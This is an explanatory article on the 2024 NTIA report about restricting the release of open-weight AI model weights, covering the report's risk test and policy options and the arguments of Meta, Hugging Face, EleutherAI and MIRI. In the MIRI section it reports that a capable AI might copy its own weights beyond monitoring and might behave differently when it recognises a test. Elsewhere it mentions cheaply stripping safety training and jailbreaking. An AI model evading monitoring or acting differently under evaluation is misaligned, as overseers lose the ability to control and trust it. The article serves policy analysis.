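# Open-weight AI developers and the 2024 NTIA report on restricting model release

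## What NTIA was asked and what it recommended

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In July 2024 it reported on whether the government should restrict the public release of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model responds to an input. AI developers disagree on this question. Some keep their weights private and offer access to the model as a service, while others post them online for anyone to download. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised against restrictions for the time being. It also advised the government to build up its ability to detect danger and to keep restrictions available as a later response.

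### Model weights and what release changes

A chatbot's model computes its answer to a question using numerical values called weights, often billions of them. Developers set these weights by training the model on an enormous number of examples. Copying the finished weights costs far less than training, which NTIA put at around $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Developers can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages so that problems have time to surface. NTIA's report concerns weights available to everyone.

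Releasing a model's weights lets outsiders fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to adapt it to the language and culture of Taiwan. Others removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without loss of performance. Users can also get around the safeguards of closed models by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning them through the company's interface. When customers fine-tune through the interface, the company can screen what they submit and mix in safety examples. NTIA found that such defenses do not work reliably once the weights are public.

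The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Anyone with enough computing power can run it privately, which helps hospitals and banks that must not send confidential records to an outside company, but also helps criminals. The developer can't withdraw the model either, because people who already have the weights can keep sharing them even if a hosting site deletes its copy. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA saw slightly more scope for legal takedown requests against very large models, because their users tend to rely on commercial data centers, but it treated release in general as irreversible.

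### The inquiry

President Biden signed the order that led to the inquiry, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then to send the President a report with policy recommendations. The order was rescinded on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

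The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights), and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards. NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the lower limit.

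NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 and gave the public until March 27 to respond. Its request for comment, published in the Federal Register (2024), contained nine groups of questions. Some were about definitions, such as whether weights count as "widely available" when 10,000 organizations have them, or only when a million do. NTIA also asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whether anyone could regain control of weights after release and at what cost, and what role hosting sites should play.

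NTIA had received 332 written comments by early April (NTIA 2024). Meta opposed restrictions, as did Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, favored limits. NTIA also held two public events and published its report on July 30, 2024.

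### A three-part test for added risk

The report judges open-weight models by their marginal risk: the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models, other technologies and already released models pose. NTIA adopted this yardstick so as not to burden open-weight models with stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risk and benefit. Commenters with otherwise different views, Meta among them, largely accepted it. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

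1. It is greater for open-weight dual-use foundation models than for closed ones. A danger that comes equally from both gives no reason to single out open release.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public. Since nobody can recall those, a restriction has most effect on models still to come.

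NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It tied the third condition chiefly to policies that would restrict release, where it creates a problem because each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could all pass even if the final one were much more dangerous than the first. NTIA did caution that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

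The test is easiest to understand from two harms in the report, one already widespread in 2024 and the other still hypothetical.

People were already using open-weight image generators to produce child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. A user needs only a set of photographs to fine-tune the model. Before generative AI, making a realistic fake took a lot of time and skill with editing software. Companies with closed models can block prompts for such images, but not perfectly. The fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. NTIA also worried that a flood of generated images could overwhelm the police and online platforms' moderators. It concluded that open-weight models had increased the marginal risk compared with both closed models and existing technologies.

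That satisfies the first condition but only half of the second, because the models involved were too small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model behind much of this material, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's lower limit, and no open-weight text-to-image model had reached 10 billion at the time. The harm therefore came from models outside the definition, which the second condition excludes, and from weights already in circulation, which the third excludes. On a strict reading, the best-documented harm in the report does not support restricting the models the report covers. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from smaller models here, and it later used the same case to show that a badly drawn restriction would miss important harms.

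For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the second condition was decisive. NTIA stated that no model of the time, open or closed, gave would-be weapon makers "uplift" (added ability) over what they could find on the internet. An endnote names AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample. NTIA also pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle, since someone with a pathogen design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

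The finding was explicitly about existing models. NTIA thought later ones might be dangerous if developers trained them on confidential or specially selected weapons-related data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. It had no answer on the first condition, because nobody knew how jailbreaking a future closed model would compare with modifying an open-weight one. Size was also a difficulty. Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that within a month of Evo's release someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

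NTIA thus had clear evidence of harm from models too small for its mandate, while the danger from larger ones had not yet materialized. Most of its other findings also concerned potential harm. It could not tell how much open-weight models added to cyberattacks, disinformation or the military research of rival states. It weighed these risks against benefits that were also hard to measure: software defense, safety research outside the big companies, independent audits, privacy, and cheaper entry for small firms. It concluded that models were changing too fast to say whether the marginal risks or the marginal benefits were larger.

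### The three policy options

NTIA considered three courses of action. The first was to restrict the release of weights through bans, export controls, licenses or mandatory staged release. NTIA noted that restrictions could keep dangerous models away from people who would modify them for harm. For instance, a limit on models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop. Restrictions could also slow rival states that build on American models.

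NTIA's list of the drawbacks of restrictions was longer. It said restrictions would make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine and could slow research on safety and bias. The first point is part of what can be called the visibility argument, that restricting release makes models harder for outsiders and governments to examine, or pushes sharing into channels that nobody moderates. NTIA also gave the relocation argument, that restrictions in one country move investment, talent or leadership to countries without them, but it said only that this could happen. It cited no evidence for this argument, though it supported the neighboring points about transparency and research with endnotes. It added that the risks would persist if other countries capable of building such models allowed their release, and that courts might treat publishing weights as speech protected by the First Amendment.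 NTIA thought narrow restrictions on particular classes of model might do less harm than broad ones.

The second option was to leave release unrestricted while the government monitors the models and prepares to respond. This gives the government time to hire experts and develop tests, preserves the benefits of openness in the meantime, and allows a later response to target a specific risk. But monitoring costs public money, and reporting duties burden small companies most and may expose trade secrets. NTIA conceded that a poorly run program could use up funds without reducing risk much. The risks of open release also remain until the government acts.

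Under the third option, the government would accept openness or promote it, for example through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least and help small businesses and academic researchers. NTIA objected that it would leave the government less able to understand or prepare for emerging risks. If an open-weight model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use the model.

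NTIA chose the second option but added part of the third, suggesting that the government support open-weight models through research funding and subsidies.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's conclusion was more guarded than its advice. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude definitively that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted, or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) leaned further toward openness, describing its recommendations as "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". It still limited the advice to "currently available systems" and left open the possibility of later restrictions.

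NTIA recommended that the government take three steps in the meantime. The first was to collect evidence by conducting and funding research and by encouraging audits, or requiring them where the law allowed. NTIA wanted these audits to include the leading closed models, because their capabilities are a good guide to what open-weight models will be able to do later. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was already planning to test leading models before and after their release.

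The second step was to evaluate that evidence against thresholds set in advance. This included measuring the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. Restrictions work best during that interval, since it may be impossible to remove the capability from circulation afterward. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, argued that the gap was shrinking. It said an open-weight model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI doubted that anyone could give a reliable general figure.

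Evaluation also required a better way to decide which models to watch. The executive order defined them partly by parameter count, which NTIA showed can quickly become misleading. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order, falls outside the definition because it has only 8 billion parameters. It still outperformed Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, though that older Meta model has 70 billion parameters and falls within the definition. NTIA recommended also considering other features, including the computing power and data used in training, the number of users, and performance on particular tasks.

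The government would act only in the third step, and only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might then ban all public distribution of a class of models, or forbid the release of weights while still allowing access through a company's servers. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and address the risks in other ways, such as better email filters against phishing or controls on dangerous materials. NTIA warned that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on agreement with other countries.

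An appendix to the report contains a template for one such decision. It addresses the risk that AI allows more people to make a weapon, making a domestic attacker more likely. The two indicators are how much expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to obtain. Specialists would estimate both, starting with adversarial tests of the most advanced open and closed models. Each combination has a set of possible responses. In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model, "materials" means restricting access to specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models with sensitive data.

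| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
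| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

The bottom row shows a threshold most clearly. If the materials are heavily regulated and making the weapon still takes a master's degree, the government does nothing. Once a hobbyist could make it, the only response listed is to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already tightly controlled. In most other cells, restricting models is one of several options. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of the process and left the real thresholds to specialists in each field.

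This procedure works only if the evidence arrives in time, and NTIA acknowledged that it might not. Most research examines models that are already public, so it is of little help in judging the next release. Without better research and monitoring, NTIA wrote, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". If the evidence comes from a closed model, the government has until open-weight models catch up to respond, but restricting the weights is of little use once an open-weight model has been released. The plan therefore depended on the danger appearing first in closed models and on the government noticing and acting in time. NTIA said the federal government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

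## Why open-weight developers opposed restrictions

In their comments to NTIA, organizations that publish or host open-weight models raised many of the drawbacks of restrictions that the agency listed. They opposed restrictions for different reasons. Meta mainly cited American leadership in AI. Hugging Face drew on its needs as a research group and its experience running a platform. EleutherAI objected that restrictions would cost a great deal and achieve little.

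### Meta: leadership and the limits of secrecy

Meta expected programmers everywhere to build on the open models available to them, so a popular American model would spread American technology and values. If the government restricted release, Meta wrote, the United States would "cede its pole position" and leave a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill. When NTIA asked commenters to name the most severe risk connected with open weights, Meta answered that the United States might restrict them while other countries kept investing in them.

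To show that competitors were ready, Meta cited models from the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba and from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. The developers all claimed that their models rivaled or beat well-known American ones. Meta noted that China had made open-source AI a stated policy aim. It also cited 5G mobile networks as a precedent. Unclear US rules on dealing with the Chinese company Huawei had discouraged some American firms from helping to write 5G standards, which Meta said made it easier for Huawei to dominate the market. These examples show that foreign competitors existed, but not that users would switch to them if American releases stopped. The 5G case is also only loosely comparable, because it concerned joint work in standards bodies rather than model releases.

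Meta's second argument was that closed weights give a false sense of security, because employees can leak them, intruders can steal them, and attackers can partly reconstruct a model by querying it many times. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta's own Llama model, which it first gave only to researchers, leaked online in early 2023, an incident NTIA cited in an endnote. Meta argued that after a closed model is stolen, only its developer knows enough about it to limit the damage, whereas many outsiders have already examined an open model.

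The argument is incomplete because a theft may give the weights to one group, while a release gives them to everyone. Meta also relied on secrecy for its own unreleased models. It promised to treat the weights of its most advanced unreleased models as core intellectual property and, until it had assessed them, to limit access to employees who needed it for their work. Meta knew of no technical way to regain control of published weights that a capable, determined adversary could not overcome.

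Meta's evidence that openness improves safety came from its earlier models. Outside researchers had found ways to trick its chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. A team at the University of Maryland used Meta's OPT model to develop watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as machine-written. Such work mostly benefits later models. Meta acknowledged that a developer can't patch an open model the way it can patch ordinary software, so flaws can persist in the copies people already have.

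Meta did ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute to develop common tests, with standard thresholds, to help companies decide how and whether to release a model. But it thought it was too early to make particular tests mandatory. It also rejected the computing power used in training as a measure of risk, since a smaller fine-tuned model might be just as dangerous. It wanted developers to keep deciding how open each model should be, which meant a developer could still publish a model that failed a standard test.

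Meta conceded that not every model should be open and said it had already withheld some. It published a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model because people could use such tools to impersonate a voice. It also withheld a model that reconstructs images from a person's brain activity. Meta thought it might be appropriate to release very advanced or novel systems to researchers first. It disagreed with supporters of restrictions about who should decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, and on what evidence.

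### Hugging Face: research access and harmful uses

Hugging Face doubted that developers could keep a capability to themselves for long. It wrote that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. After OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an interface, for example, Meta released OPT and the BigScience research project released BLOOM in 2022. The software company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million, far less than the first closed products had cost. Hugging Face concluded that cost and trade secrets were unlikely to keep the best models exclusive to their current developers. The open versions came later, however, and in July 2024 NTIA described American open-weight models as less powerful than proprietary ones.

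On national security, Hugging Face argued that hostile states do not need other people's weights, because they would probably prefer to build their own systems. It also thought that narrow tools are often easier to adapt to a particular attack, and that people can sometimes produce disinformation more cheaply than a large language model can. For misuse in general, it described when open weights could pose a greater risk than access through an interface:

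- The attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the interface does not offer.
- Software can easily recognize the output as malicious. If it can't, the company running a closed model will struggle to block the output too. Computer code is a hard case, since similar code may serve malware or a legitimate program.
- The closed model's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them.

This is a demanding test, and it gives little weight to imperfect safeguards, which may still put off casual users.

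Hugging Face named non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures or videos of real people made without their agreement, as the most serious and pressing risk from new models. It based this judgment on how severe the harm is, how easily it spreads, and how much openness contributes to it. But the models that worried it most were far smaller than the proposed thresholds for dual-use models, and a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. Hugging Face therefore wanted policy to target harmful uses and to give guidelines for all models, open or closed. The fake recording of President Biden's voice in early 2024 showed that closed systems can also be misused, since it was blamed on a customer's account at ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning as a service.

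One argument against restrictions was that some research requires a model's weights, or internal data that companies do not consistently provide through an interface. To measure a model's energy use, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. To find out whether it has memorized private text, has hidden biases or was trained on the test questions, they may need its internal calculations or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Companies can also replace the model behind an interface, or rewrite users' prompts, without telling anyone, which can make results impossible to reproduce.

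Open models also make new tests easier to develop. Hugging Face refined its bias measurements on open image generators before applying them to commercial ones. Other researchers used Llama 2 to develop a method of stealing a closed model's last layer through its interface, which helped reveal the weakness before criminals could exploit it widely.

Hugging Face also distinguished between sharing weights on a hosting platform and sharing them by torrent. A platform can attach warnings, require users to apply for access (gating), point people to safer models, or remove a model. Hugging Face had limited access to GPT-4chan, a model that disproportionately produced harassing text, and had acted against models trained to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. It also required documentation for anything on its site with more than 10,000 downloads. Mistral had shared weights by torrent,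 as xAI did with Grok in March 2024. Torrents offer none of these controls, so anyone who wants to correct or withdraw a model has to reach its users another way.

### EleutherAI and other opponents of restriction

EleutherAI's comment called restrictions on open-weight models a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit, according to *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a summary by the Open Source Initiative. The Initiative is a nonprofit that also wrote to NTIA in support of open-source AI. EleutherAI argued that open weights let users control what a model does, study its internal behavior while it runs, and examine how it was trained, and on what data, for signs that it is unsafe for a particular purpose. It added that open models cost less to run and suit work with confidential records.

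This argument depends on outsiders being able to inspect training data as well as weights. Meta did not release the training data for its models, citing the risk to privacy, and opposed any requirement to give outsiders access to it. With a model like Llama 2, outsiders could therefore carry out only some of the safety checks EleutherAI described.

EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, had made a related case to the US Senate in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. She asked for more funding for open research so that the United States could maintain its leadership in innovation and AI safety, and she warned against a trend toward secrecy and privatization.

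Researchers at Stanford and Princeton gave the developers some support but asked for less. In their comment, published by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), they asked the government to assess marginal risk before singling out open models. They also said open models increase transparency and counter the concentration of power. Meta cited work by researchers from the same two universities for its approach to marginal risk.

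According to the Open Source Initiative, the software company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks and that developers should be free to release even the most advanced models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) urged NTIA to distrust sweeping claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing risk.

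### The relocation and visibility arguments

One of two predictions that recur in these comments and in NTIA's report is that restrictions would shift investment, talent or leadership abroad. The argument is most persuasive as a chain of steps. Developers around the world want models they can download and modify, and several countries can produce them. If an American restriction removes the American models, users turn to foreign ones and build their products and technical standards around them. The United States then loses influence, while the dangerous capability remains available from a supplier it can't regulate.

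Meta made most of this argument, but it wrote about lost leadership and growth and did not predict that laboratories or researchers would leave the country. NTIA raised that possibility, and the last step in the argument also comes from NTIA. When NTIA asked about differences between countries' rules, Hugging Face raised a different concern, that legal uncertainty could hamper international research teams.

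The argument depends on whether foreign developers can produce comparable models without building on American weights. NTIA wrote that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to make models of similar ability. If foreign developers depend heavily on such releases, a restriction would slow them down too, and they might take longer to fill the gap left by American models.

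Hugging Face's list of tests that require a model's weights strongly supports the argument that restrictions make models harder to examine. Meta and EleutherAI made similar points. A government that bans open release would have to rely more on what companies choose to reveal about their own products.

Some outside scrutiny could continue even if the release of weights were restricted. Hugging Face suggested that an independent organization could grant access for particular research projects, and it described secure computing environments where approved researchers could study a complete model. It warned that these environments take a lot of computing power and staff time. Either arrangement would probably give access to fewer people, and someone else would choose them.

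The second half of the argument, that restrictions push sharing into unmoderated channels, is an inference from Hugging Face's comment. The company explained that platforms can moderate the models they host, which is not possible with torrents, but it did not predict that a restriction would move people to torrents. The inference is plausible for models already in circulation, because users who lose access on a public site can share copies among themselves. It is weaker for future models, because a large American company that obeyed the law would not secretly share new weights. Those weights would reach a torrent only through a leak, a theft or a release from abroad. Mistral and xAI had also chosen torrents when no restriction was in force.

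### What NTIA accepted

The visibility argument directly influenced NTIA, which recommended against restricting weights partly because a ban would limit the evidence the government needed to judge these models. NTIA also found that most useful testing requires access to the weights, though the weights alone are not enough for the most thorough tests.

The NTIA report also accepted much of Meta's case about leadership. It said that the availability of American models might discourage other countries from building their own and lead developing countries to use fewer models from rival states. It added that applications built on American weights would not necessarily uphold democratic values. Contrary to Meta's prediction about standards, the report suggested that countries with stricter rules might have more influence, because governments looking for a way to regulate AI tend to copy existing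 laws. In that case, openness would reduce American influence over international standards.

Hugging Face observed that open models follow closed ones and concluded that secrecy would not contain a capability. NTIA thought the same pattern offered a chance to prepare by testing the leading closed models. It also disagreed with Hugging Face about hostile states, which it thought might well use American models to save the time and money of building their own.

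NTIA partly followed the developers on regulation. It agreed with Hugging Face that the best way to address a risk is often to focus on how people use a model. Hugging Face had recommended starting with voluntary reporting, and Meta had advised against binding rules for the time being, but NTIA left open the possibility of both mandatory audits and later restrictions.

### Commercial interests

Most of these commenters stood to gain from the policy they recommended. Meta said that outside developers had suggested dozens of improvements to Llama 2 and reported bugs in it, which led to changes in Meta's next models. A widely used Llama would also give Meta influence over the tools other companies build. Meta could more easily afford to give the weights away than a company that relies on selling access to its models, because Meta could use Llama in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

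Hugging Face's platform depends on developers sharing models, and its preferred safeguards would give hosting platforms a central role. Databricks, which had its own open model, proposed that legal duties fall on whoever deploys a model. Free models can lower costs for the startups that venture capital firms such as a16z invest in. According to the Open Source Initiative, the startup investor Y Combinator told NTIA that a growing number of startups were using open models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, had less to gain commercially, but limits on publishing weights would have affected its work, and its director was seeking public money for open research. As a16z pointed out, companies selling closed models had the opposite interest, because restrictions could protect them from free competitors.

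These interests matter more when an argument is hard to check. Anyone can check whether a test of energy use or memorization requires the weights, but Meta's forecast of lost American leadership is much harder to verify, and Meta would benefit if the government believed it.

Meta also defended the right to publish weights, but it did not promise to publish its own. It told NTIA that it decided case by case, and that for some developers it might not make business sense to release a model "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training. It cited estimates that training a next-generation language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. If Meta or another American developer stopped releasing its best models for that reason, the vacuum Meta warned about could arise even without government restrictions.

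## The case for limiting the release of dangerous models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted limits on future models and largely accepted the openness of existing ones. In its comment to NTIA, MIRI (2024) wrote that the AI systems of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, mainly because they were not capable enough. It acknowledged that open access lets many more researchers study models and work on reducing their risks, which it considered an important reason to make current models more open. But it wanted the government to set a precedent, before models became more dangerous, that developers should publish weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm".

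Under MIRI's rule, missing evidence counts against release. NTIA's plan, which came four months later, lets release go ahead by default in that case.

### Why MIRI wanted confidence before release

MIRI argued that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called such predictions a "fun guessing game". Tests of the finished model help, but they can't rule out a dangerous skill. Testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do, use tasks that poorly represent the real danger, or overlook a way of causing harm.

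People also get more out of models after release by fine-tuning them, finding new ways to prompt them, or building scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a long task. A model that looked harmless at release could therefore become too dangerous later, and wide release lets many more people experiment.

MIRI warned that fine-tuning can both strip a model's safeguards and teach it dangerous skills it lacked, so even a sound finding that the original was safe might not apply to modified copies. A company running a closed model can monitor prompts, answers and fine-tuning, perhaps using another AI system to protect users' privacy, while someone who runs a downloaded model avoids this monitoring altogether. MIRI conceded that monitoring closed models is imperfect and that attackers may find jailbreaks faster than developers can block them.

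These problems matter more because release is irreversible. MIRI knew of two lines of research that might change this, one on models that run only on particular hardware and the other on models that resist fine-tuning for specified tasks. It found the second promising, but only for models that lack dangerous abilities to begin with.

MIRI's longer-term worry was losing control of the AI itself. A capable enough system might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor it, which MIRI called "self-exfiltration". Major developers might learn to prevent this, but if the weights were public, every group running the model would need to take the same precautions. Smaller or careless groups would be less likely to do so.

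MIRI suggested a way for developers to gain the confidence it asked for about deliberate misuse. Evaluators, including outside ones, would try to complete dangerous tasks with the model's help, using every available enhancement. If the evaluators fail, and have good reason to think they have seen the model's full abilities, the model may be safe to release. Testing for harm that a model might cause on its own is harder, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. MIRI cited early signs of such recognition in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

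MIRI wrote that it was not yet feasible to gain confidence that a model lacks a given capability. Applied strictly, its rule would then block every release, including those it was willing to accept. MIRI avoided this by judging the models of 2024 too weak to be catastrophic, but it did not say how strong a model must be before the uncertainty should stop its release. It thought the computing power used to train a model was, for the time being, an adequate guide to which developers should share safety information. It expected that measure to go out of date because the computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. It wanted a regulator with the power to change thresholds quickly, and in the long run it preferred to measure dangerous abilities directly.

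MIRI also suggested that, as a substitute for open research, the government could fund ways for researchers to study the internals of powerful models without receiving the weights. One option was the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power and data. Hugging Face had described similar arrangements and warned about their cost. MIRI considered the cost justified because it believed developers should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

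### How release can strengthen rival states

Another argument for restriction is that open-weight models could help rival states, even if no model is catastrophic. In 2024 NTIA judged many American open-weight models to be more advanced than most closed models built in other countries. A rival state could download one and spend the money it saved on new products or on training specialists. Its armed forces could adapt the model for tasks such as recognizing targets, simulating combat or jamming signals. Such models are cheap and can run where network connections are poor, which makes them easier to use in military systems.

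NTIA also thought that open weights could undercut US export controls on advanced chips, which limit the computing power that rivals can use to develop military AI. A state that downloads an American model can use it without having the chips needed to train it. The state would still need chips to run the model at scale or to train a successor, so the controls would still have some effect.

Three months after NTIA's report, Reuters published an example in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, using 100,000 records of military dialogue, to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and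 supporting operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The license prohibited military use and espionage, but Pomfret and Pang pointed out that Meta had few ways to enforce it on a public model. In November 2024, Meta changed the policy in favor of US government agencies, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The change could permit those agencies to use Llama, but it could not prevent others from using the model.

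Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most models. The comparison is weak, because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training. There are better reasons to be cautious about the case. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its capabilities. They also dated the underlying model to February 2023, when Meta was offering the first Llama only to researchers. If the ChatBIT team used that version, the case may reflect a failed attempt to limit access as much as a decision to publish.

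Even so, the example reverses the relocation argument. Meta feared that a restriction would hand leadership to other countries, but here publishing the model is what gives another country the capability. A popular American model might spread American standards and also help a rival's army. How much it would help depends on how far American open-weight models are ahead of what the rival already has. Hugging Face expected hostile states to prefer building their own systems, and a state with equally good models would gain little from an American release. NTIA did not know how much open weights added to foreign military research, or how much they replaced work that would have happened anyway.

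OpenAI made a related case for closed models. It told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT in cyber operations, and that it could do so partly because it ran the model itself. NTIA replied that these hackers had chosen a closed model, which suggested that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available.

That reply shows that closed models don't keep adversaries out, but it is poor evidence of whether adversaries prefer them. OpenAI could detect misuse only on its own service, and a hacker running an open-weight model at home would leave no record with the developer. The same limit applies to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors, and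 all the cases necessarily involved Anthropic's own closed models. Anthropic cut off the activity and shared intelligence with the authorities where it saw fit, neither of which the developer of a downloaded model can do.

### Biological and chemical weapons: the evidence from closed models

In 2024, NTIA found no model that gave would-be weapon makers more help than the internet did. In 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helped beginners with real laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each.

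The five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central ones: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus (one that researchers commonly use to deliver genes). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

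The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. An analysis designed after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

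The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't exclude a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warned against treating its result as a worst case.

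The trial used only closed models, but ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. In that respect it resembled using an open-weight model of similar ability, which users can run without filters. The trial did not test the other advantage of open weights, the ability to fine-tune them on specialist biological data.

Models have improved since. Anthropic considered its 2025 models, including the Claude Opus 4 used in the trial, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology. It could no longer give that assurance for its current models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for helping to make known chemical and biological weapons. It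 did not apply the higher threshold, for novel weapons, because the model's weaknesses limited how well it could replace scarce human experts.

The classification is a company's judgment about when to add safeguards, and it doesn't measure how much a novice could achieve in a laboratory. It is compatible with the trial, which used models more than a year older. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards, which it can enforce because it controls the servers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of the same model. Fable, the form for general use, has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. MIRI's argument applies to this model, because a developer that published the weights could not maintain the division between the two forms.

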